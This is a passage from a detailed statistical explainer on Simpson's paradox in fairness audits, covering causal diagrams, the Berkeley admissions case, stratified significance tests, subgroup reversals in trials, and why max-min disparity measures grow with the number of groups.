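Michael Kearns and co-authors call this kind of hidden disparity fairness gerrymandering. To limit it, they proposed a fairness definition that weights each subgroup's gap by the subgroup's size. Buyl and De Bie treat fairness gerrymandering as a separate problem from Simpson's paradox, and the weighting identity shows the difference. In a reversal, the gap has the same direction in every stratum, but unequal mixes across strata reverse it overall. Here the gap between men and women is +100 points among Black applicants and −100 points among white applicants, and the two average to zero because men and women have the same racial mix.

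Standardising to a half-and-half racial mix would not help, since men and women already have that mix. The auditor has to look at the individual cells, or at least at the gap between men and women within each race.

Exact cancellation depends on the sizes of the cells. If 80% of both the men and the women were Black, the same model would accept 80% of men and 20% of women, and an ordinary audit by gender would show the gap. Partial cancellation doesn't require such specific cell sizes, and it accounts for the −0.1 points in the Berkeley data. Women's leads in departments A, B, D and F almost exactly offset men's leads in C and E when the departments are weighted by the women's mix of departments.

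## Deciding whether the overall or the subgroup comparison matters

When the overall comparison and the comparison within strata disagree, an auditor has to decide which one to act on. More data won't help, because both sets of rates accurately describe the same people.

### Why the numbers cannot decide

*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) uses an example of 80 invented patients, half of whom took a drug. Overall, 50% of the treated patients recovered, compared with 40% of the untreated. But the drug looks harmful when men and women are compared separately. Among men, 60% recovered with the drug and 70% without it. Among women, 20% recovered with it and 30% without it. Men recovered more often than women whether or not they took the drug, and they made up 30 of the 40 treated patients but only 10 of the 40 untreated ones. This imbalance makes the drug look beneficial overall,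 so a doctor should trust the separate comparisons and not prescribe it.

Now suppose the same counts describe patients with low and high blood pressure, measured after treatment, instead of men and women. Low blood pressure is more common among the treated patients, perhaps because the drug lowers it. If so, comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would leave out that benefit, and the doctor should trust the overall comparison and prescribe the drug.

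Simpson made a similar point in his 1951 paper with a pack of cards, for which the combined table gives the sensible answer. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) suggests that this dependence on labels may be the real Simpson's paradox. Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick argued in 1981 that no statistical criterion can identify the right table. *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) notes that some researchers reject the causal reading and treat the reversal as purely statistical. They are right about the arithmetic, but a doctor still has to choose between the tables to decide whether to prescribe the drug.

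### Three causal diagrams

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only people who have the same value of it, such as men and women who applied to the same department. How conditioning changes a comparison depends on the variable's position in the diagram.

It may be a common cause of group membership and the decision:

disability ← age → loan decision

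Older applicants are more likely to be disabled, and a lender may reject applicants close to retirement more often. Disabled applicants would then have a lower approval rate even if the lender ignored disability. Comparing applicants of the same age removes this misleading difference.

The variable may instead be a step on the path from group to decision:

sex → department → admission

Sex may also affect admission directly. Conditioning on department blocks the effect that runs through department choice and leaves the direct effect. If there is no confounding, the overall comparison gives the total effect. Both comparisons can then be correct because they measure different effects.

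Finally, the variable may be a common effect, such as selection into the data:

group → included in the records ← decision

Conditioning on a common effect creates an association between its causes. Suppose a model refers 20% of the 1,000 patients in each of two groups. The records include every referred patient, but only 80% of the unreferred patients in group A and 40% of those in group B. The auditor finds 200 referrals among 840 patients in group A (23.8%) and 200 among 520 in group B (38.5%), a gap of 14.7 points that doesn't exist in the population. The gap appears because group and referral both affect who enters the records, and using only these records conditions on that common effect. To correct it, the auditor has to find the missing patients or learn how likely each kind of patient was to enter the records.

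Pearl's back-door criterion gives two conditions for estimating the total effect of one variable on another by conditioning on a third. The third variable must not be an effect of the supposed cause, and it must block every path between the cause and the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing at the cause. Conditioning on a common cause blocks the path through it, and conditioning on a common effect opens one.

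Controlling for every available variable can therefore give the wrong answer, even if all of them come before the decision. Pearl describes a hypothetical study in which students who smoke get higher grades overall, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again within every combination of age and parental income. In one of Pearl's diagrams, the comparison can reverse five times in a row, and the correct answer alternates between the combined and the separate data.

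The causal account also explains why reversals seem impossible. Pearl proves that an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subpopulation must make it more likely overall, if the action doesn't change the subpopulations' relative sizes. A drug doesn't change anyone's sex, so it can't harm both men and women yet help people overall. But sex may well affect which department someone applies to, so this result doesn't cover university admissions.

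*Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (Hovhannisyan, 2024) offers a broader defence of the within-stratum comparison. If the stratifying variable has two values and a common cause with two values underlies the data, conditioning on either gives the same direction of association, even if the common cause is unobserved. This doesn't settle cases where the common cause is in doubt, such as when an auditor believes that sex influences department choice and therefore assumes a different causal diagram.

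### Two readings of the Berkeley data

Bickel and colleagues distinguished bias, an association between sex and admission too strong to attribute to chance, from discrimination, which occurs when sex influences a decision although it is irrelevant to the applicant's qualifications. Berkeley admitted 277 fewer women than expected if men and women had equal chances across the university, but 60 more than expected given each department's admission rate. Either figure can be evidence of discrimination only if the men and women who applied in each field were equally qualified. Bickel and colleagues assumed they were because testing this would have been very difficult.

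If department choice is a legitimate explanation, these figures largely clear the admissions committees of discrimination. Pearl supports this reading in his books on causality, where he equates discrimination with the direct effect of sex on the decision. Bickel and colleagues argued that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards fields that were more crowded, less well funded and often worse for employment. On their account, the committees were fair on the whole, but the school system and wider society had already limited women's chances.

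The university itself may instead have steered women away from some departments. Some departments may have advertised in ways that put women off, or had a reputation for treating them badly. Conditioning on department would then remove part of the discrimination from the audit. The university could also have underfunded programmes that attracted many women, which would lower admission rates there for both sexes. A diagram of individual applicants leaves out such a policy.

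*Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that a causal diagram can show how a disparity arises but not whether the cause is fair. Courts sometimes have to decide whether it is. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a company required a high-school diploma for better-paid jobs, which disproportionately excluded Black workers. The US Supreme Court ruled against the requirement because the company had not shown that the jobs needed it. Comparing only workers with the same education would have hidden the disparity at issue.

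Even the direct effect is hard to isolate. The statistician William Kruskal raised the possibility that an applicant's state of residence affected both department choice and admission. Department would then be a common effect of sex and residence, so men and women within a department could differ in where they lived even if male and female applicants overall did not. That difference could create or hide a gap in admission rates.

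### Conditional parity and legitimate factors

Conditional statistical parity turns the judgment about explanations into a fairness definition. A model satisfies it if people who share the same legitimate factors have the same selection rate whatever their group:

P(selected | group, factors) = P(selected | factors)

According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), a factor is legitimate if ethics or the law can justify it. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* treats Berkeley's department-level figures as a possible justification for the overall disparity.

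The definition is useful only if the factors are well chosen. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that the definition lets decision makers game the system and create a self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, an employer could give men the best assignments and later cite their experience as a legitimate reason to promote them. The survey recommends that domain experts or legal officials choose the factors. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) gives similar advice for conditional demographic disparity, the related measure described earlier.

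Experts can also disagree about which variables to control for. In a lawsuit over Harvard's undergraduate admissions, the plaintiffs' expert, Peter Arcidiacono, estimated that an Asian American man with a 25% chance of admission would have a 36% chance if he were white and otherwise the same. Harvard's expert, David Card, controlled for other variables, including interview performance, and the disparity disappeared. Controlling for interview ratings would hide discrimination if interviewers rated Asian Americans unfairly, but leaving the ratings out would exaggerate it if they measured relevant qualities accurately.

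### Whether race and sex can be causes

Some statisticians object to treating race and sex as causes. Paul Holland argued in 1986 that a cause must be something an experimenter could in principle assign. On this view, an arrow from sex to department choice in a causal diagram has no clear causal meaning, and saying that someone did well because she is a woman only describes an association.

Pearl and others reply that causes need not be things people can manipulate. The moon, for example, causes tides although nobody can move it. Another response is to study how decision makers perceive race. Experimenters can randomly assign names to otherwise identical job applications and compare employers' responses. This makes the treatment clear but narrows the question, because the experiment can't measure how race affected applicants' schooling or earlier careers.

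Holland's objection matters in practice when the direction of an arrow in the causal diagram is uncertain. Religion may affect how much education people get, making education a step on the path from religion to employment. Education may instead change people's religious beliefs, making it a common cause of religion and employment. In US survey data, about 20% to 40% of respondents changed their reported religion at least once over four years. An auditor who wants the total effect of religion should condition on education only in the second case.

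Pfohl and colleagues avoid part of this dispute by drawing no causal arrows from group membership to other variables. Their diagrams include unmeasured factors that affect health or other outcomes and are more common in some groups than in others. An auditor can then investigate which differences between groups account for unequal performance without claiming that race itself causes those differences.

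### Why even the best predictor performs unequally

These diagrams connect the group, the outcome and the covariates, which are the facts about a person that a model can use. Covariates sometimes cause the outcome, as smoking causes heart disease. Sometimes the outcome causes the covariates, as an infection causes a fever. Pfohl and colleagues study four basic differences between groups:

| Setting | Direction | What differs | What stays the same |
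|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Covariates cause outcome | How common each covariate value is | Risk for people with the same covariates |
| Outcome shift | Covariates cause outcome | Risk for people with the same covariates | How common each covariate value is |
| Label shift | Outcome causes covariates | How common the outcome is | Covariates of people with the same outcome |
| Presentation shift | Outcome causes covariates | Covariates of people with the same outcome | How common the outcome is |

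Two more complex diagrams combine the differences in each direction. An optimal predictor, which gives the true probability of the outcome for its inputs, does not guarantee equal performance in any of these settings. A group's true positive rate depends on how many of its members have high or low risks, as in the earlier example of patients with 60% and 10% risks.

If an optimal predictor uses group membership, its scores mean the same thing in every group. Among people with a score of 30%, for example, 30% will have the outcome whichever group they belong to. True and false positive rates will generally still differ between groups. They are guaranteed to match only under label shift, and only if the model doesn't use group membership. Auditors who require equal error rates will therefore often reject the most accurate model.

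That would be a mistake only if accurate prediction serves the fairness goal, the recorded outcomes are unbiased, and the data represent the people the model will serve. If selection into the data depends only on the covariates or the group, an optimal model that uses both still estimates risk correctly for the full population, but selection that depends on the outcome distorts those estimates.

Pfohl and colleagues simulated this by keeping 80% of people with the outcome and 40% of those without it. A true risk of 50% then appears as 67% in both groups. In another simulation, they kept 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but 50% of those with it in the first group and 25% in the second. A true risk of 50% then appears as 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A model could fit these records perfectly and still underestimate both groups' risks by different amounts, and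 testing it on more records from the same source would not reveal the error.

### Weighted evaluation

To separate performance differences from differences in who belongs to each group, Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a weighted comparison to the usual subgroup rates. The auditor chooses a control variable, such as a set of covariates, and takes three steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each person belongs to the group, given that person's value of the control variable.
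2. Calculate the model's performance across the whole population, using these probabilities as weights.
3. Subtract the weighted result from the group's own unweighted result.

A result near zero suggests that the control variable accounts for the difference. In the invented university example, group B makes up 20% of applicants to the easy programme and 80% to the hard one. Its acceptance rate is 36%, 14 points below the 50% rate for all applicants. Weighting each applicant to the easy programme by 0.2 and each applicant to the hard programme by 0.8 lowers the population rate to 34.4%, which puts group B 1.6 points ahead. This lead is smaller than its 5-point lead over group A because the whole population includes group B.

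With a few strata, the method amounts to standardisation using the group's own mix. An auditor who estimates the probabilities of group membership with a model can also control for many variables at once, or for continuous ones such as income. The weights can't exceed 1, which helps with small groups. Reweighting a small group to resemble the whole population requires dividing by the probabilities instead, so one person with a 0.1% probability of membership would count as 1,000 people.

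Controlling for covariates can hide a bad model. Suppose a model ignores group membership and makes poor predictions for a kind of patient who is common in one small group. Under covariate shift, it makes equally poor predictions for similar patients in other groups, so controlling for the covariates removes the gap between groups. The auditor also needs the unweighted results because these patients still receive poor predictions.

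Pfohl and colleagues tested their theory on simulated data, with 50,000 people for training and 20,000 for testing in each setting. They compared groups by log loss, which penalises inaccurate probabilities. For models that didn't use group membership, controlling for covariates removed the gap between groups only under covariate shift or when the covariates almost identified each person's group. Controlling for the outcome removed the gap only under label shift, where 50% of one group and 10% of the other had the outcome, and only for models that didn't use group membership.

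They also used Californian census records from 2013 to 2018 for two prediction tasks. The first was to predict which of about 950,000 people earned more than $50,000. The share who did ranged from 20% of Hispanic people to 50% of white people. The second was to predict which of about 729,000 people on low incomes had public health insurance. That share ranged from 29% of Asian people to 51% of Black people. Covariates explained more of the differences in performance between groups for income than for insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the model improved insurance predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that otherwise similar people in different groups had different chances of coverage.

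The smallest group in the income data, with 8,910 members, combined Native American, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people. Income scores did not mean quite the same thing for this group as for others. Training a separate model reduced the problem, but adding race and ethnicity to a shared model did not, possibly because the group was too small a part of the training data. Pfohl and colleagues leave to future work how to separate such estimation errors from unavoidable performance differences. This is a substantial limitation for intersectional audits, where many groups are far smaller.

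### Pooled gains that hide declines

Auditors can also stratify by the kind of task instead of the kind of person. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) studied bias spillover, in which reducing a model's bias on one attribute increases it on another. They trained three small language models to give less gender-biased answers, then tested them on nine attributes using BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 multiple-choice questions. Half the questions are ambiguous, so the correct answer is "unknown" or something similar. The other half include enough information to identify the right person or group.

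Accuracy across all questions rose for every attribute in all three models. For physical appearance, however, it fell on the ambiguous questions:

| Model | All questions | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68.7% → 75.1% | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 65.7% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.5% → 80.7% | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

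Paraschou and colleagues relate this result to Simpson's paradox, but it is masking rather than a reversal. Large gains on clear questions outweighed the losses on ambiguous ones, whereas a reversal would require accuracy to fall on both kinds of question while rising overall. The mix of questions also hardly changed, with ambiguous questions making up 51% of Mistral's valid answers before training and 50% afterwards.

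The pooled score still combines two importantly different kinds of error. A wrong answer to an ambiguous question names someone without evidence and may rely on a stereotype, while a wrong answer to a clear question may only reflect excessive caution. The results are consistent with the models having become more likely to name someone, but the experiment doesn't establish that explanation.

The falls of 11 points for Mistral and 14 for Llama are too large to attribute to chance, since each model was tested on 788 ambiguous questions about appearance. Qwen's fall is only 19 questions. Paraschou and colleagues report it as highly significant, but the same Qwen results include an impossible p-value of 1.611, so the significance levels reported for Qwen may be unreliable. Llama also became significantly less accurate on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and disability, while Mistral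 and Qwen showed no significant decline on either.

### The cost of controlling

Every variable an auditor conditions on divides the data further. Comparing the 32 cells of the diabetes data within six hospital departments would create 192 cells and cut the average cell from 156 patients to 26. If the true selection rate were 20%, the standard error in an average-sized cell would rise from 3.2 to 7.8 percentage points. Adding a yes-or-no variable would leave 13 patients per cell on average.

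The shortage is worse when applicants are spread unevenly across departments. Dividing the 25 women who applied to Berkeley's department B among four racial categories and four age bands would leave an average of fewer than two per cell. Bickel and colleagues considered evidence from very small departments "really worthless" for distinguishing gross bias from no bias.

Averaging results across strata recovers some precision. In the university example, the standard error of group B's overall acceptance rate is 4.8 points. Reweighting the group to match group A's mix raises the standard error to 7.2 points, because the 20 people who applied to the easy programme now receive 80% of the weight. The adjusted rate is only as precise as one from a simple sample of about 41 people, although the group has 100 members. The average can also miss serious bias in a small department, which has little influence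 on the total.

Weighted evaluation doesn't require separate cells, but it still needs enough people to estimate who is likely to belong to a group. The diabetes data would provide six examples of Hispanic women over 80. Models that borrow information from larger groups can reduce the noise, but they require further assumptions. An auditor therefore needs a causal reason to control for each variable, and some evidence that it differs between the groups and affects the decision enough to justify the lost precision.

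## Telling a real reversal from a chance one

When strata are small, chance alone can put two groups in the wrong order. So an auditor who finds strata that contradict the overall comparison has to check whether the contradiction would hold in a larger sample before asking what causes it.

### How often small strata mislead

Suppose a model selects 40% of group A and 30% of group B in every stratum, and the auditor samples n people from each group per stratum. The standard error of the gap is √(0.24/n + 0.21/n). With 10 people per group, it is 21 points, about twice the true gap, and group B appears ahead about 32% of the time under the normal approximation. Across six such strata, the chance of at least one reversal is 1 − 0.68⁶, or about 90%.

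| People per group in each stratum | Wrong order in one stratum | Wrong order in at least one of six |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 90% |
| 50 | 15% | 61% |
| 100 | 7% | 34% |
| 250 | 0.9% | 5% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 800,000 | about 1 in 140,000 |

The normal approximation ignores ties, which are common with 10 people. Exact binomial probabilities give a 24% chance that group B is ahead and a 17% chance that the groups tie. Counting half the ties as wrong gives 32% again. Across six strata, the exact chance of at least one wrong order is 81%, or 96% if ties count as wrong.

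A full reversal requires every stratum to contradict the total, so one contrary stratum is not enough. Chance produces full reversals most easily when the groups have different mixes across strata but no true gap within them. The different mixes create an overall gap, while each stratum is equally likely to favor either group. Ignoring ties, two strata will both contradict the overall gap one time in four, and six strata will all do so one time in 64. Adding strata therefore makes partial disagreements more common and full reversals rarer.

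### Testing for a consistent gap

The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test combines the evidence from all the strata to check whether one group does consistently better within them. It has three steps:

1. In each stratum, multiply one group's size by the stratum's overall success rate. This is the number of successes to expect if both groups had the same rate.
2. Subtract the expected number from the observed number, and add up the differences across strata.
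3. Square this total and divide it by the sum of the strata's variances.

A stratum with N people, m successes, and groups of n₁ and n₂ members has variance n₁n₂m(N − m)/(N²(N − 1)). The result is significant at the 0.05 level if it exceeds 3.84, regardless of the number of strata.

A well-known medical reversal shows how the test works. Nehmiz (2016), in *A Bayes view on Simpson's paradox*, gives the counts for 700 kidney-stone patients, who had either open surgery or a percutaneous operation, which reaches the stone through a small puncture:

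| Stones | Open surgery | Percutaneous | Expected successes, open | Observed minus expected | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) | 76.8 | +4.2 | 6.8 |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 189.4 | +2.6 | 12.4 |
| Both | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) | | +6.8 | 19.2 |

The statistic is 6.8²/19.2, or about 2.4, which is not significant (p ≈ 0.12). The overall lead for percutaneous surgery isn't significant either, at 4.6 points with a standard error of 3.0. So this textbook reversal could be due to chance. The difference in stone sizes between the two groups is far too large to be chance, since 75% of the open operations but only 23% of the percutaneous ones were for large stones. But it remains uncertain whether open surgery works better for stones of the same size.

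In the six Berkeley departments, women received about 15 more offers than expected. The statistic is 1.5, which is also not significant, even though department A alone admitted 19 more women than expected. Men's slightly higher admission rates in departments C and E offset part of that excess, and the other departments add to the variance.

The test's main weakness is that gaps in opposite directions cancel. For the model that accepted every Black man and white woman and rejected everyone else, the statistic comparing men with women within each race would be exactly zero. A significant result shows only that a group leads on balance within strata. To establish that it leads in every stratum, an auditor would need a significant gap in each one, and few audits have enough data to show that.

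The test works well with many small strata because its accuracy depends mainly on the totals. But a stratum adds no information if it contains only one of the groups or if everyone in it gets the same decision. Pooling can't make up for a small sample. With 10 people per group in each of six strata and true rates of 40% and 30%, the test would detect the gap only about 21% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 60 people per group in each stratum.

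### Testing whether gaps differ in sign

When some strata favour one group and some the other, the auditor needs to know whether the direction of the gap truly reverses or only appears to by chance. Medical statisticians call a true reversal a qualitative interaction, as opposed to a quantitative one, in which the gaps differ only in size. Gail and Simon published a test for qualitative interactions in 1985.

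For each stratum, the auditor divides the gap by its standard error and squares the result. The auditor then adds up the squares separately for strata with positive gaps and strata with negative gaps. The test statistic, Q, is the smaller of the two sums, so it is large only when there is strong evidence of gaps in both directions.

SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, the manual for a common statistics program, gives the p-value for K strata as

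p = Σ P(χ²ₕ > Q) × C(K − 1, h)/2ᴷ⁻¹, summed over h from 1 to K − 1

Here χ²ₕ is a chi-square variable with h degrees of freedom, and C(K − 1, h) is the number of ways to choose h strata from K − 1. The formula uses K − 1 because false alarms are most likely when one stratum has a very large gap and the others have none. Each of the others then has an even chance of appearing to go the other way. Solving for p = 0.05 gives these critical values:

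| Strata | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q must exceed | 2.71 | 4.23 | 5.43 | 6.50 | 7.48 |

*Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014) applies the test to a trial of cooling patients during surgery for brain aneurysms. Among men, 69% of cooled patients and 57% of the others had a good outcome. Among women, the figures were 64% and 66%. The men's gap is 2.37 standard errors above zero and the women's is 0.39 below it. Squaring these gives sums of 5.6 and 0.15, and Q is the smaller, far below the threshold of 2.71. An ordinary interaction test, which checks only whether the two effects differ, gives p = 0.03. There is fair evidence that cooling helped men more than women, but almost none that it harmed women.

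The result is similar for the Berkeley data. The sum is 26.4 for the four departments where women led and 1.7 for the two where men led. Q is the smaller sum, and with six strata it would have to exceed 7.48, so the men's leads in departments C and E could easily be due to chance.

The Gail-Simon test has low power because it requires evidence of gaps in both directions. With two strata, each gap must be at least 1.65 standard errors from zero. If the true rates for two groups are 55% and 45% in one stratum and 45% and 55% in the other, the auditor would need about 415 people per group in each stratum for 80% power. If only one of six strata goes the other way, its gap must be at least 2.7 standard errors from zero. Steven Piantadosi and Gail proposed an alternative that uses only the largest and smallest gaps, and claimed it has more power when only a few strata go the other way.

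The test is also less reliable in small strata, because it assumes that each gap is roughly normally distributed and that its standard error is accurately known. Neither assumption is safe with 10 people per group, and if both groups have rates of 0% or 100%, the estimated standard error is zero and the calculation fails. Bayman and colleagues cite a warning from Mervyn Silvapulle that the usual critical values may be wrong in small samples and that the test is probably sensitive to outliers.

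A non-significant Q is therefore weak evidence that all the gaps have the same sign. Bayman and colleagues also analysed the cooling trial with a Bayesian model. The prior probability that the effects on men and women had opposite signs was 16%, and the data raised it to 64%. But the probability that cooling improved good outcomes by about 10 points or more in one sex and reduced them by as much in the other was close to zero. Auditors, too, will often find it more useful to ask whether there are large gaps in opposite directions than whether a tiny gap has crossed zero.

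### Aspirin and star signs

The standard warning about subgroup reversals comes from ISIS-2, a trial that tested treatments for suspected heart attacks on 17,187 patients in 417 hospitals. The trial's report, *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (1988), found that 9.4% of patients given aspirin died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 11.8% of those given a placebo. Aspirin reduced the odds of death by 23%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points.

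The investigators then divided the patients by astrological sign. Among those born under Gemini or Libra, aspirin appeared to increase the odds of death by 9%, with a standard error of 13 points. For the other ten signs combined, it reduced the odds by 28%, with a standard error of 5 points. EBCTCG, a collaboration that pools breast cancer trials, reports 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 with placebo among the Gemini and Libra patients.

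Even a trial this large produced a subgroup result in the wrong direction. The Gail-Simon test would not have found a significant reversal, because the harmful effect is only 0.7 standard errors from zero and Q is about 0.5. An ordinary interaction test might have found a significant difference, since the two effects are nearly three standard errors apart. That difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the investigators picked these two signs after seeing the results, and there are 66 possible pairs among the twelve signs.

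Aspirin also appeared not to help two subgroups that sound more plausible, diabetics and people who had already had a heart attack. The ISIS-2 report notes that these differences were only about as strong as the astrological one. It calls the lack of benefit after an earlier heart attack implausible, because aspirin significantly reduced further heart attacks in the same patients. Chance can also exaggerate benefits. EBCTCG describes an earlier trial, ISIS-1, in which the drug atenolol reduced early deaths by 30% overall but by 71% among people born under Leo.

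The ISIS-2 investigators concluded that the overall result was the best estimate for each star sign, and probably the best guide to the direction of the effect in medical subgroups too. The second conclusion is less safe to apply to a fairness audit than the first. A drug that works in most patients will often work the same way in the rest, but separate admissions committees can have different biases. A gap in one department that runs opposite to the overall gap is therefore more credible than the drug's apparent harm to patients born under Libra, though it still needs to be based on enough applicants.

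### How common reversals are

The probability of a reversal, which Pavlides and Perlman (2009) estimated by simulation, can also be calculated exactly. It is 1 in 60 for a table of two groups, two outcomes and two strata if every possible set of proportions for the eight cells is equally likely.

This figure describes true proportions, so it excludes the chance reversals that small samples produce. It also treats the sizes of the groups and strata as random. A calculation for fixed group sizes would suit an audit that samples a set number of people from each group, but Nehmiz notes that this was still unsolved in 2016.

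*In Search Of* (Downey, 2021) looked for reversals in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and found 19 among 84,118 combinations of two opinion questions and a demographic grouping. Many were probably noise. In one, people with less confidence in the press were slightly less likely to accept premarital sex overall but slightly more likely to accept it within each of three political groups. Most of these trends were not significant.

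Downey treats every trend as a coin toss and estimates that unrelated variables would produce a reversal across three groups one time in eight. That estimate must be far too high, or the search would have found many more reversals. The overall trend usually goes the same way as the trends within groups because it comes from the same people.

A few of the reversals made sense. Within each racial group, for example, people with higher incomes were more likely to support a law against racial discrimination in house sales. Overall they were less likely to, because high earners were more often white and white respondents supported the law less.

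### Searching for reversals automatically

A search that also looks inside subgroups finds far more reversals. Yang, Pei and colleagues presented an algorithm in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (November 2025). It compares pairs of groups that differ in one attribute, such as men and women with the same education, and then splits each pair by another attribute.

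Many of the reversals it finds are duplicates. If everyone in a dataset who works as a nurse also works in a hospital, "female nurses" and "female nurses in hospitals" are the same people, and any reversal involving one also involves the other. Two attributes that split the data identically cause the same problem. The algorithm groups such duplicates together:

| Dataset | Records | Reversals found | Share with a duplicate | Left after merging duplicates |
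|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 48,842 | 3,880 | 20.3% | 3,460 |
| Mushroom (edibility) | 8,124 | 6,878 | 47.8% | 4,931 |
| Loan (approval) | about 3 million | 18,330 | 21.7% | 16,293 |
| Diabetes (health survey) | 253,681 | 1,464,250 | 44.7% | 1,065,189 |

Merging duplicate reversals removes fewer than the percentages suggest, because one from each set remains. In the diabetes data, merging removes 27% and leaves over a million. There are about four reversals for every person in the dataset, so they cannot all be separate facts about the population.

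The definition is also broad. It counts cases where the groups have equal rates in every stratum but different rates overall, and it ignores strata that contain only one of the groups. It sets no minimum size, and one of the paper's illustrations has just seven records.

Yang and colleagues tested each reversal by randomly changing the outcomes of 5% of the people involved, rather than using a significance test to rule out chance. They repeated this 10,000 times and called a reversal robust if it persisted in at least 95% of the trials. In a separate test, they changed which stratum 5% of the people belonged to. Reversals in larger groups persisted more often, and the researchers concluded that the patterns reflect genuine properties of the data.

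That conclusion is too strong. Changing 5% of outcomes tests whether a reversal can withstand recording errors, but drawing a new sample would usually change the rates more. For a group with a true rate of 30%, changing 5% of outcomes produces a little under half as much random variation as ordinary sampling error. A reversal could therefore pass the test and still fail to appear in another sample. The test also doesn't account for the large number of comparisons, so an auditor would need the corrections described in a later section.

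*Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau and Fariha, December 2025) describes ExDis, a method that tries to explain contrary trends as well as find them. ExDis takes two groups, an outcome and a causal diagram supplied by the user. It finds subpopulations above a minimum size, looks in each for a factor that affects the two groups differently, and selects a short list of explanations with little overlap.

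In a US medical survey, 37% of men and 45% of other respondents often felt nervous. Among divorced people aged 51 to 63 whose doctors had advised them to exercise, the figures were 47% of men and 43% of others. The researchers call this Simpson's paradox, but an opposite gap in one subpopulation is not a full reversal. A 4-point gap would need about 1,200 people in each group to be statistically significant, even if the auditor had chosen that subpopulation in advance. The minimum subgroup size excludes the smallest groups but doesn't correct for searching through many larger ones. The causal explanations are only as reliable as the diagram the user supplies.

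## Why measured unfairness grows with the number of groups

Comparing several models by reading through the rates of 40 subgroups is hard, so auditors often condense the rates into a single summary measure. Two common choices are the max-min difference, which is the highest subgroup rate minus the lowest, and the variance of the rates across groups. Lum and colleagues show that these measures overstate the true disparity on average, because sampling noise makes groups look more different than they are.

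A few people can determine an audit's result. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a model trained on COMPAS, a US dataset for predicting reoffending. The model's equalized odds difference, the largest gap in true or false positive rates between any two groups, was 1.000, the maximum possible. It fell to 0.296 when groups with fewer than 30 test records were excluded, although those groups contained only 8 of the 1,235 records.

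### An example with no true disparity

Suppose a model is 80% accurate for every group, and an auditor tests it on 5,000 people divided equally among K groups. The true max-min difference is zero. If the observed rates are independent and roughly normally distributed, the expected difference is

d₂(K) × √(0.8 × 0.2 × K/5,000)

The square root is the standard error of each group's rate. The constant d₂(K) is the average range of K draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* lists d₂(K) for up to 50 draws, and SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data* gives 5.015 for 100 draws.

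| Groups | People per group | Standard error | d₂ | Expected max-min difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.8 points | 1.128 | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 500 | 1.8 points | 3.078 | 5.5 points |
| 15 | 333 | 2.2 points | 3.472 | 7.6 points |
| 40 | 125 | 3.6 points | 4.322 | 15.5 points |
| 100 | 50 | 5.7 points | 5.015 | 28.4 points |

Exact binomial probabilities give an average gap of 27.9 points for 100 groups, so the normal approximation is close. On average, the best of those groups would appear to have an accuracy of 93% and the worst 65%.

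The expected difference grows because dividing the same people among more groups makes each rate noisier, and because more groups create more chances for an extreme result. Going from 10 groups to 100 multiplies the standard error by 3.2 and d₂ by 1.6.

This makes it unfair to compare disparities across attributes with different numbers of groups. Lum and colleagues give the example of an auditor who divides people into 15 age bands and 40 languages. In the table, the expected difference is about twice as large for 40 groups as for 15, so a model that treats everyone equally would appear to have a bigger problem with language than with age. Uneven group sizes can reverse this, since a few tiny age bands may add more noise than 40 languages of moderate size.

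Some of the growth may still be real. A group's rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates, so splitting groups further can never reduce the true max-min difference and may reveal a disparity that the broader groups hid. The measured difference combines any real increase with the extra noise.

### Why the errors don't cancel out

The gap between two groups chosen in advance, such as group B's rate minus group A's, does not have this upward bias. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond "Biased or Not"*, simulated classifiers that made errors equally often in two groups and found that small samples could inflate or deflate the measured gap. These errors in the measured gap average out over many samples, unless the auditor records only the gap's size and ignores its direction. If the true gap is zero, estimates of −6 and +6 points average zero, but their sizes average 6.

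Jensen's inequality makes this argument general. For any convex function, such as an absolute value or a square, the average of the function is at least as large as the function of the average. Write Yₖ for group k's observed rate, μₖ for its true rate, and Ȳ and μ̄ for the averages across groups. Then

E|Yₖ − Ȳ| ≥ |E(Yₖ − Ȳ)| = |μₖ − μ̄|

so a group's observed distance from the average is, in expectation, at least as large as its true distance. Lum and colleagues use this argument for the mean and the largest of these distances, and rely on simulation for the max-min difference. A similar argument works there too. The highest observed rate is always at least as high as the observed rate of the group that is truly best, so its expected value is at least that group's true rate. In the same way, the expected value of the lowest observed rate is at most the true rate of the worst group.

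For the variance, the size of the bias has an exact formula:

expected observed variance = true variance + (1/K) Σ σₖ²

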